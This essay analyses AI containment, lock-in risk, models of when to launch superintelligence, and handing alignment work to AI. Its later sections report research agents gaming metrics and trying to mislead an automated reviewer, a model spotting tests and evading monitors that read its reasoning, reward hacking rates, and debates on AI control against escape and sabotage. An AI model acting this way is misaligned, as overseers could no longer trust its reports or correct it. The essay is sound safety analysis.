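Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" considers how strict enforcement might have to be. He suggests that technology may at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and countries cannot reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. People's motives also vary so much that a few would probably use a destructive technology if they could.

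Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way for anybody to cause a nuclear explosion with simple materials. A treaty between governments would not have stopped a single angry person with a workshop. Governments would have had to watch nearly everyone to stop such people before they acted.

Bostrom describes a hypothetical "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings for forbidden activity, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output.

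The political risks are clearly larger than the financial cost. Bostrom warns that a despot could use the panopticon to crush opposition, or a majority could use it to control every part of people's lives. Effective global governance would also carry risks, since nobody could escape to a better-run country if the world's government became bad. He argues that if the world is vulnerable in this way, people have some reason to want the ability to build a panopticon, and that this reason has to be weighed against the dangers. He does not recommend building one now.

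The burden of containing AI depends heavily on how long containment lasts. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres would hardly affect most people's lives. But if a home computer could train a dangerous system, enforcement might require something much closer to Bostrom's panopticon. This is why *Introducing Plan A* treats the spread of cheap computing as a reason to finish within a few decades.

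### When the regime is the catastrophe

Tyrannies have usually ended because the leader died, the successors wanted something different, subordinates rebelled, or a foreign army invaded. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in "AGI and Lock-In" (2022) that advanced AI could remove most of these causes. The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs that is practically impossible to reverse.

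The argument starts with preserving values. A regime could store a detailed digital description of its goals, or store the AI systems that understood them. Keeping many copies would make accidental change very unlikely. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks. With three independent copies, the majority is corrupted about 0.03% of the time, and with 11, less than one time in two billion.

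AI systems would then have to carry out those goals. They would not grow old, and if one's values began to change, others could compare it with a stored version and restore it. If the regime also had no serious military or economic rival, outsiders could not overthrow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could plausibly last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue that this is technically possible, not that anyone will do it or that the values would be bad.

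The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that making values permanent is dangerous, even with good intentions. People in every age have held moral views that later generations found appalling, and there is no reason to think the present is an exception. If a world government had made its values permanent in 1700, slavery might never have ended.

In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guesses that there is a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government arising within the next thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, but raises it to 25% if the world unites under one government. The gap between these guesses is important because some people think lasting containment requires a single world authority.

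A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe in its own right, so its risk should be counted together with the risk of AI takeover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of takeover this century is 30% without a world authority and 5% with one. If the authority has a 0.2% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the total risk over the century is about 22%, and the authority is worth having. If the yearly chance is 0.4%, the total is about 36%, and the world would be safer without the authority.

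*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of bad lock-in as medium under an international halt, medium if governments continue to regulate AI lightly, and high if the United States races to build advanced AI and dominate the world with it. These ratings imply that a halt would not make lock-in much more likely than it already is. The paper comes from MIRI, which favours a halt, so its ratings are not neutral, but there is a good argument for its rating of a halt. A halt would prevent advanced AI, which is the technology that could make a regime permanent. A government run by people would still have leaders who die and officials who change their minds, although today's AI could already help it watch its citizens.

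An aligned superintelligence with no rivals might keep AI risk low forever, as advocates of existential security hope. But if it served a bad government, or a good one with a serious moral blind spot, it could just as reliably prevent people from correcting the mistake.

### Keeping a way out

One reply is to make containment temporary or at least revocable. Yampolskiy recommends an "undo" button for whatever path people take with AI, and the same advice applies to the authorities that control AI. Governments could give a treaty an expiry date or hold regular votes on whether to continue it. They could also limit inspectors' powers to chips and data centres, or divide control among several countries. Dividing control would also avoid the fear that Critch expected a single dominant project to cause.

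These protections make containment less durable. Suppose governments have to renew a treaty every ten years and each vote has a 10% chance of failing. Even if nothing else goes wrong, the treaty has a 73% chance of lasting 40 years, which takes three renewals, and a 39% chance of lasting a century, which takes nine.

Real treaties have had the same difficulty. New START had a fixed term, so it expired when the United States and Russia did not replace it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It still lets a country leave with three months' notice, which protects members from being bound by a treaty that no longer serves them but also gave North Korea a legal way to withdraw.

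MacAskill calls a related problem the "lock-in paradox". To keep the future open, people may have to make some institutions permanent, because otherwise somebody could lock in something much worse. A constitution does something similar when it makes free elections very hard to abolish but leaves most laws open to change. An AI treaty could protect members' right to vote on its limits more strongly than it protects the limits themselves.

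MIRI calls the ability to impose a halt later an "Off Switch". It would be less intrusive than an immediate halt, and governments could stop using it when they no longer needed it. But the monitoring would have to be ready in advance, and Bostrom points out that a surveillance system kept in reserve is dangerous even if its builders never intend to use it, because somebody else might.

An open-ended AI treaty with regular votes on whether to end it seems safer than one with an expiry date. If members wait too long to end the treaty, they can correct that at the next vote, whereas releasing a dangerous superintelligence too early might be irreversible. But this advantage depends on members keeping the real power to end the treaty, which becomes harder as enforcement requires more surveillance.

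## When waiting longer lowers total risk and when it raises it

Members of a treaty who can vote to end it still have to decide when to do so. Safety research makes a launch less risky the longer they wait, but other dangers accumulate, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or a violent breakdown of the treaty. Researchers who have modeled this trade-off reach answers ranging from launching at once to waiting for decades, mostly because they disagree about how dangerous each year of waiting is and whose losses count.

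### The basic rule

In 2021, Damon Binder proposed a very simple model, which Bostrom describes as trading accumulated background risk against the one-off risk of superintelligence. The background hazard is m per year, and p(t) is the chance that a launch at time t causes an existential catastrophe. The chance that humanity survives both is

e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. In the model, a successful launch ends all the background dangers. If a real launch would end only some of them, m should include only those, because people face the others either way.

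Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. The derivative of the product with respect to time is

e^(−mt) × [−p′(t) − m(1 − p(t))],

where −p′(t) is how fast the launch risk is falling. Waiting therefore helps as long as −p′(t)/(1 − p(t)), the proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch, is greater than m. Suppose another year of research would raise that chance from 80% to 84%. This is a proportional gain of 5%, so the year is worth waiting if the background hazard is below about 5%.

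Now suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls continuously at 20% a year, so it halves about every three and a half years. The best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to m/(m + 0.2).

| Background hazard per year | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 30 years | 0.05% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 18.5 years | 0.5% | 97.7% |
| 1% | 7 years | 5% | 89% |
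| 2% | 4 years | 9% | 84% |
| 5% or more | none | 20% | 80% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the best waiting time depends on the background hazard. If someone waited 18.5 years because they believed the hazard was 0.1% a year, and it was actually 2%, their chance of survival would be 69%, compared with 80% if they had launched immediately.

Waiting also has to produce safety progress. If the launch risk starts at 20%, waiting is worthwhile only if the launch risk falls proportionally more than four times as fast as the background hazard accumulates. With a background hazard of 2% a year, a halt that cut the launch risk by only 5% of its value each year would raise total risk.

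But the rule covers only the next moment, so it can mislead when progress comes in bursts. Suppose the launch risk stays at 50% for 45 years and then drops to 5%, roughly as Yudkowsky and Soares might hope if a new generation of enhanced researchers solved alignment. Before the drop, no single year of waiting is worthwhile by itself, but waiting the full 45 years still raises the chance of survival if the background hazard is below about 1.4% a year.

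A frightened government may also launch earlier than is best for humanity. If it sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, it will want to launch after seven years, even if the yearly risk to humanity is only 0.1%. If a safety breakthrough then cut the launch risk to 4%, the government would want to launch at once, although humanity would still do better to wait another ten years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly argue that once any dangerous technology exists, standing still is not safe, and the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero. This is a good reason not to stop all progress, but it doesn't show that superintelligence should come soon. A treaty could hold back superintelligence while people kept developing vaccines and better computer security, which would lower the background hazard and make a longer wait worthwhile.

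### When a failed treaty restarts a race

The 2% row in the table could represent a treaty with a 2% chance of failing catastrophically each year. This is pessimistic, since none of the past regimes considered above ended in an existential catastrophe. A failed AI treaty might instead restart a race, which would be less bad because the race could still turn out well.

Suppose the treaty has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, on top of a background hazard of 0.1%. If it collapses, the racers ignore all the safety research and launch at the original 20% risk. The best wait is then about 11 years, and the chance of survival is about 93%. At a 3% yearly chance of collapse, close to the rough historical average, the best wait is about nine years and the chance of survival is about 92%.

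If the racers used the research and launched as safely as the treaty's members would have that year, the chance of collapse would be no reason to launch sooner. A collapse would only bring forward a launch that the members could have chosen. So it matters a great deal whether safety methods remain available and easy to use after a treaty fails.

### Waiting from the point of view of people now alive

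Bostrom's 2026 paper is instead about when to launch superintelligence for the benefit of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing. Bostrom therefore compares AI development not to Russian roulette but to heart surgery, in which the patient might also take the risk of waiting for a more skilful surgeon.

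Bostrom begins with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that everyone's death rate could fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

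which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while the launch becomes safer. The structure is much like Binder's, but the risk from waiting is now the chance that an individual dies, which he sets at a constant 2.5% a year. The table shows the waits his formula gives.

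| Launch risk at the start | Falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Most waits are shorter than ten years. If progress is very fast, the launch soon becomes safe, and if it is very slow, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. But the risk can still be high after a short wait. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its current value, the formula puts the launch at about nine years, when it would still have a 32% chance of killing everyone.

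The constant death rate makes waiting look more harmful than it is. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, because most people are young enough that their deaths are decades away. With 0.8% instead of 2.5%, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 11 years rather than the eight months in the table. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. Even so, Bostrom's case for short waits seems considerably weaker than his table suggests.

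Bostrom's later models change the answer less dramatically. In these models, the best wait is longer for people who care less about the distant future, because centuries of extra life count for less. But if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, caring less about the distant future can shorten the wait. The best wait is also longer for people who are unwilling to risk the years they have for a much longer life. Bostrom also points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

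Better medicine could justify a much longer wait. Bostrom suggests that if doctors found a way within five years to slow ageing by 90%, people might sensibly wait 50 years for a safe launch, because that delay would harm them less than a ten-year wait does now.

### Whether to pause early or late

The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects moderate safety progress before AGI exists, because researchers cannot yet study the system that will matter most. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it in their research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year after that, and then diminishing returns.

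He therefore suggests that developers move quickly towards AGI and pause before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his examples, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, people gain by reaching AGI sooner because the productive period of research then starts earlier.

A late pause also lets developers use test results to decide when to launch. In another of Bostrom's models, researchers test the system each time they cut its risk by a fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. Developers launch sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This is better than fixing a date in advance, as long as the people in charge will act on bad results.

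Gan reaches a different conclusion about timing. In his model, another month of pause is worthwhile if

safety knowledge gained × hazard still ahead > hazard of standing still.

Each unit of knowledge lowers all later hazards by about the same proportion, so it is more valuable when more of the danger is still to come. Gan's main scenario also has a 75% risk over 18 months at full speed. A 12-month pause at the start, with research computing power moved to safety, cuts that risk to 15%, and starting the pause later does no better. Near the end, even a short pause adds risk, because the existing model is already dangerous and little development remains for the new knowledge to make safer.

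Waiting to pause can lower total risk if safety research becomes more productive as models improve and early knowledge goes out of date. When Gan assumes that productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to begin the pause is after about nine months. The risk is then 27%, only slightly lower than the 30% for a pause at the start.

Gan and Bostrom disagree mainly about how dangerous a finished system is while researchers study it. In Bostrom's main models, AGI causes no catastrophe until its developers launch it. In Gan's, a powerful model adds to the hazard every month it exists. A late pause therefore depends on successfully confining a very capable system for months or years, and people who doubt this is possible should prefer to pause earlier.

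An early pause also has risks. If nothing bad happens, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when they need to. Bostrom also warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. A pause that governments described as brief could also become permanent, because there is always a new reason to postpone the launch.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of dangerous technology, distinguishes learning by developing a technology from learning by waiting. It judges in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. This judgment is reasonable as far as learning is concerned. But the lack of harm so far doesn't show that a pause would have been useless,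 because safety research done in 2023 might have reduced later risks.

### Running AI at a constant yearly risk

In the models so far, people launch an AI only once. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023 working paper, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones instead considers an AI that adds to the risk of extinction each year people use it. In his example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. He asks how long people should run it before switching it off and keeping the wealth gained.

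Jones estimates that Americans currently value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. In the example, where AI brings 10% growth and 1% risk a year, another year of AI is worthwhile until that figure reaches ten, the ratio of growth to risk. The figure rises with wealth, so another year of AI eventually stops being worth the risk.

How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a 57% gain in consumption and a 4% risk of extinction. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, the ratio is only five, and they should switch it off immediately for either value of γ.

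The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also improves health. In a second model, the extinction risk comes all at once when people adopt AI. With γ at 2, a risk of up to 5% is worth taking for faster growth alone. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra wealth does. This is also why such large risks are acceptable in Bostrom's simple model.

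### Objections to these models

Bostrom and Jones both treat a chance of human extinction much like the same chance of dying from any other cause. Jones acknowledges that his calculations don't distinguish between 10% of people dying and a 10% chance that everyone dies, and that many people think extinction is worse. If those people are right, the acceptable risks should be lower.

A commenter on Bostrom's paper illustrated this problem by pointing out that, in the simple model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option horrifying, and the first may be worse, since it would probably leave no future generations. Bostrom replied that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading, because the model shows only that life expectancy would rise. He also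 thought that deliberately killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers were the same.

The models also average over everyone, so they can fail to show who benefits. Suppose only a tenth of people received the treatment that let them live for 1,400 years, while everyone else had 40 years left. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would still be 77%. But any risk from the launch, however small, would shorten life expectancy for the nine people in ten who didn't receive the treatment.

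Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't address consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. The surgery comparison makes the omission more noticeable, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission.

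In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom agreed that the patient should make the final decision about surgery, but said that working out the trade-offs is still useful to whoever decides. He expected that the real decision about AI would probably not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer Häggström's question about who should be allowed to take the risk.

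Häggström also worries that policymakers will remember the conclusion and forget the assumptions. Bostrom conceded that the paper might be misused this way. He offers its focus on existing people as one part of a more complicated view, not as the correct view all things considered. The paper also says that its analysis does not imply any particular policy. But it sometimes calls surgery the appropriate comparison without repeating that this depends on whose interests count, so Häggström's worry seems justified.

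All of these answers also depend on the assumed rate of safety progress. Jones leaves out the possibility of delaying AI to make it safer, and says that his calculations apply once people can't lower the risk any further. Gan tries to find rules that would work across a range of rates. He considers a regulator who wants to cap the monthly hazard without delaying AI by more than a year. In his scenario, no policy can achieve this if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he estimates from the AI Futures Project's judgments. A regulator who can't rule out productivity that low would have to accept either a longer delay or a higher risk.

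### When future generations count

Binder's model and Bostrom's give very different optimal waits before launch. In the earlier example, the launch risk starts at 20% and falls continuously at 20% a year. In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait for people now alive is about three years, when the risk is still 11%. If the goal is humanity's survival and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the best wait is 18.5 years, when the risk is 0.5%.

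The longer wait raises humanity's chance of survival from 89% to nearly 98%. By Bostrom's measure, it also lowers the life expectancy of people now alive from about 1,160 years to about 890, because more than a third of them die before the launch. Someone who gives great weight to future generations will still prefer the longer wait, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing and a delay of a few decades would take little from them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this point of view if they reduced existential risk.

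Even modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. Another commenter reran Bostrom's model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% launch risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, which cuts the launch risk from about 19% to 6%. If people would give up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter considered, and in most of those cases they would still expect to live for centuries.

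Counting future generations can also favour taking more risk. Jones finds that people who give more weight to the future should accept less risk in exchange for wealth, but may accept much more in exchange for longer lives. In one example, AI halves the death rate for every later generation, and adopting it is worthwhile even with a 90% chance of extinction. But Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people can wait for a safer version, later generations can have the longer lives without such a high risk of extinction.

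The best argument for haste that still gives full weight to future generations is that humanity might go extinct while it waits. If the background risk of extinction were 2% a year, the best wait would be only about four years, even for someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival. Bostrom fears that AI just short of AGI could raise this risk by spreading biological weapons or provoking a major war. He also said he would favour a much slower pace if people could somehow become safe from such dangers, individually and collectively.

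## What would show that the dangerous period has ended

Anyone who waits for a safer time to build superintelligence must be able to tell when that time has come. This is difficult because many years without a catastrophe could mean that the danger has ended, that some arrangement is temporarily holding it back, or that it has not yet become apparent.

Infectious diseases provide an example of each. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination by the 1980s because the virus no longer circulated anywhere, and the disease has not come back. Measles is rare in many rich countries, but outbreaks return where parents stop vaccinating their children. HIV spread for decades before doctors described the first cases of AIDS in 1981, so the people at risk had no warning until then.

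The risk from smallpox, unlike measles, stayed low after most people stopped working to keep it low. By the same test, the dangerous period for AI has ended only if the hazard would stay low without present efforts, such as inspections and safety research, even as technology improves. The hazard may be low today only because nobody can build the dangerous system yet.

Nobody can run this test in full, because dropping every safeguard could cause the catastrophe. But people can run parts of it, for instance by studying a model with its safeguards removed inside a secure facility, or by watching what happens in countries that never adopted the rules.

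Even partial tests can be much more informative than waiting. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely. The yearly hazard is 0.01% if the danger has ended, 0.5% if a treaty is suspending it, and zero for now if it has not shown itself. After ten quiet years, the chance that the danger has ended is still only 34%. Suppose people instead run a trial that AI would pass 95% of the time if the danger had ended and 20% of the time otherwise. A single pass would raise the chance to 70%.

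### Five ways the danger might end

The table compares the endings that people have proposed.

| Proposed ending | What people would have to observe | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced treaty | Superintelligence would stay out of reach for a very long time even if the treaty collapsed | Perfect compliance |
| Defences that outpace attack | Ordinary defences hold against each new generation of unrestrained AI | Defences that hold only against existing models |
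| One dominant protective system | It can stop every rival, its values stay stable, and people can still correct it | Quiet that it enforces, or reports that it controls |
| Alignment methods that work for stronger systems | Methods chosen in advance work on far more capable models, and even careless developers use them | Success on models too weak to reveal a flaw |
| Handover to trusted AI | The AIs' research is sound even where people cannot easily check it | Convincing errors, or good behaviour only during tests |

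Almost by definition, a treaty that works suspends the danger rather than ending it. Thirty years of perfect compliance would show that the treaty was effective, but not what would happen without it. It would be more useful to estimate how quickly somebody could build a superintelligence if the treaty collapsed. If cheaper chips cut that time from ten years to six months, the world would be less safe even though nobody had broken a rule. Dismantling chip factories would lengthen the time, but the danger would return once somebody rebuilt them. The treaty could therefore end safely only if the dangerous period ended in one of the other ways.

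Defences might pass the test if people maintained them out of ordinary self-interest, as banks maintain their vaults. But a defence tested only against weaker attackers can look strong until a better one arrives. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

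Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network during the test and that a technical error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result does not show that attackers will always win. But the institute thinks that models with similar abilities may become freely downloadable in 2027, after which no company could withdraw them. To end the danger, defences would have to hold against those models and their successors. They would also have to cover other attacks, such as engineered diseases, where a fix takes much longer to roll out than a software update.

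A dominant protective AI could easily pass the test, since it would go on stopping dangerous projects even if people made no effort. A tyrannical AI could pass just as easily if the test counted only the danger from its rivals, so the test must also count the danger from the protective system itself. People would need sources of information that the system did not control, and they would need to have successfully corrected it on something it would have preferred to keep. Even then, the system might accept small corrections until it was strong enough to refuse a large one.

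Alignment methods have to work on systems more capable than the ones researchers used to develop them. The best evidence that they do would be a series of correct predictions, in which researchers settled on their method before training a much stronger model and the model turned out as they expected. But a short series is weak evidence, because a method with a 10% chance of failing at each new generation would still have a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

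A sound method might also fail the test if people don't use it. If it makes AI slower or more expensive, a company in a hurry may skip it once regulators stop checking. Alignment methods would end the danger by themselves only if they were so cheap and useful that nearly everyone adopted them without enforcement, and if the few who didn't could not do irreversible harm.

### The case for letting AI finish the work

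Plan A ends in a handover, and so do some of the shorter plans that Ryan Greenblatt described. A handover is attractive because people would not have to work out how to align a superintelligence. Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has argued that human researchers should instead aim to replace themselves safely with AI agents, which could then take on the harder problems. People would have to align only one generation of AI, whose abilities they could still more or less understand.

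Greenblatt wants that generation to be AIs that people can trust at least as much as well-regarded human experts, including on important questions where nobody can check the answer. Meeting this standard would require showing that the AIs have good judgment and try hard on problems where nobody could catch them cutting corners, as well as that they are not plotting against anyone. He would prefer them to be no smarter than the top human experts, and would want several years before anybody had to build something much smarter. The AIs could spend those years on aligning superintelligence, or they could recommend a longer delay or a completely different kind of AI.

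In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how people could come to trust the research itself. He proposes using AI first for empirical research, where experiments help show whether an idea works. Automated researchers could do a huge amount of this work, including experiments on how to evaluate research, either by examining the finished product or by examining how the AI produced it. People could then use the improved evaluation methods on research that is harder to check.

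A handover would not end the danger immediately. The technology would be just as dangerous the next day, so although people could stop working to contain it, the AIs would have to take over that work and keep doing it. Clymer accepts that the situation may still not be fine once AI has replaced human researchers. The danger would end only when the AIs found a lasting solution and put it in place.

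Much depends on whether mistakes become more or less likely as each generation of AI aligns the next. If each of ten generations has a 5% chance of getting its successor wrong, the chain has about a 60% chance of going well. If the first generation has a 5% chance of error and each later one has half the previous generation's chance, the chain has about a 90% chance of going well. Supporters of an early handover expect something like the second case, because better researchers should make fewer mistakes. But each generation also has a harder problem to solve, since its successor is more capable.

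### Research that only looks right

John Wentworth thinks an early handover could fail even if the AIs weren't trying to cause harm. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he criticises work on AI control, which aims to prevent disasters even if an AI is trying to subvert its developers' safeguards. He argues that the first highly useful AIs probably won't kill everyone, and that most of the danger comes from the stronger systems that follow. In his view, the first AIs matter mainly because people will rely on them to make the later ones safe.

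Wentworth expects them to produce "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The developers cannot try the proposed solution on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and they have little experience with the problem. They therefore miss the errors, conclude that they have solved alignment, and build the superintelligence.

He also doubts that the obvious checks would help. If researchers ask the AI to look for flaws in its own proposal, it may respond with arguments that persuade them, because such arguments are easier to find than a real solution. An AI inclined to please may argue that the researchers' favourite idea will work. Even if researchers correctly conclude that the AI is not scheming (secretly working against its developers), it can still be wrong.

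Buck Shlegeris, a leading advocate of AI control, replied that this was a reasonable account of the field's limitations but a poor argument for giving control less than about 20% of all safety research effort. He thought stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research was clearly worthwhile. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they mainly disagreed about how likely early AI is to scheme and how hard scheming would be to fix, but that neither had really argued the point. Both can be right about what a handover needs, since it could fail through either sabotage or honest error.

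*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) has since described the risk of honest error in more detail. It considers a plan in which AI agents build safety cases for successive generations of AI and take over the research once they outperform people at every relevant task. It argues that this could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases even if no AI sabotaged the work.

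One reason is that errors in different pieces of research are likely to be related. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the agents share training data and often the same underlying model, while the people checking them share biases of their own. Several arguments for safety could therefore fail at once, just as AI monitors can when they share a blind spot, and more papers would not help if they made the same false assumption.

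Carlsmith's proposal is a partial answer, because better evaluation could expose a shared assumption. But researchers would need to know that their improved methods still worked on problems they could not check, which is close to the original difficulty.

### Automated safety research in 2026

AI is already good at some kinds of safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem about training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers.

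Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested a wider range of problems in August, covering ten common failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions. A separate benchmark stayed hidden to test whether improvements generalized.

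The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants. The methods also improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared them with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours and together covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

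The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from roughly 150 attempts. The result is still impressive evidence that AI can do this sort of work cheaply and well. A more important limitation for a handover is that every failure in the study already had a benchmark. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, and they would have no score to optimise for a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

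One of the experiments came closer to a handover. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is encouraging, but Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, and Sonnet 5 was working towards the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. The result is weak evidence about whether an AI could align a successor far more capable than itself.

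Monitors also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. However, another copy of Opus 4.8 confirmed the suspected cases, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots. People can miss cheating too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an analysis of logs from automated research at Arcadia Impact, describes a researcher who knew the task well but did not notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric.

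AI does much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten safety researchers score 135 AI-written proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher had been very confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as that researcher 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimated that other experienced researchers would do so 77% of the time. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its maximum reasoning effort, and scored 48% at low effort. Every other model they tested did about as well as guessing.

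The 77% measures agreement, so a model with better judgment than the researchers could in principle score badly. That seems unlikely to explain these results, because swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The sample is small. A commenter on *TASTE* also calculated that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and noted that the models could not search the web. People and models might both do better with more time.

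The human results are also discouraging. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, and the 77% figure applies to pairs selected because one proposal seemed clearly better. If experts struggle to agree on which proposals are promising, they may also struggle to notice when an AI's finished research is subtly wrong. This supports Wentworth's objection, although judging a proposal is a different task from checking a result.

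AI has made much faster progress on research that produces a clear score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments for eight problems in AI development. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score, and this advantage had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. This result is compatible with the TASTE result because TasteVal gives models a fixed problem and lets them learn from each experiment, whereas TASTE requires a judgment with no feedback. Together, the results suggest that AI could speed up the development of dangerous systems before it can be trusted to decide whether those systems are safe.

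In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the forum writer frmsaul (2026) argues that people should respond by creating more benchmarks for safety research. This would probably help, and it would free human researchers for other work. But a handover depends on whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which frmsaul gives as an example of a question that is hard to turn into a score.

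### When the model knows it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave well only because somebody is watching. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his review of the model's system card (OpenAI's safety report), and concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume that future versions will always detect when they are being tested.

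This makes good scores hard to interpret. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking in tests by the company Gray Swan, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Suppose, for illustration, that the model recognised 90% of the tests and never cheated in those. Its rate in the other 10%, and perhaps in real work, would then be 8%. The model may be as honest as it looks, since it could recognise a test without behaving differently, but the score alone cannot show whether it is.

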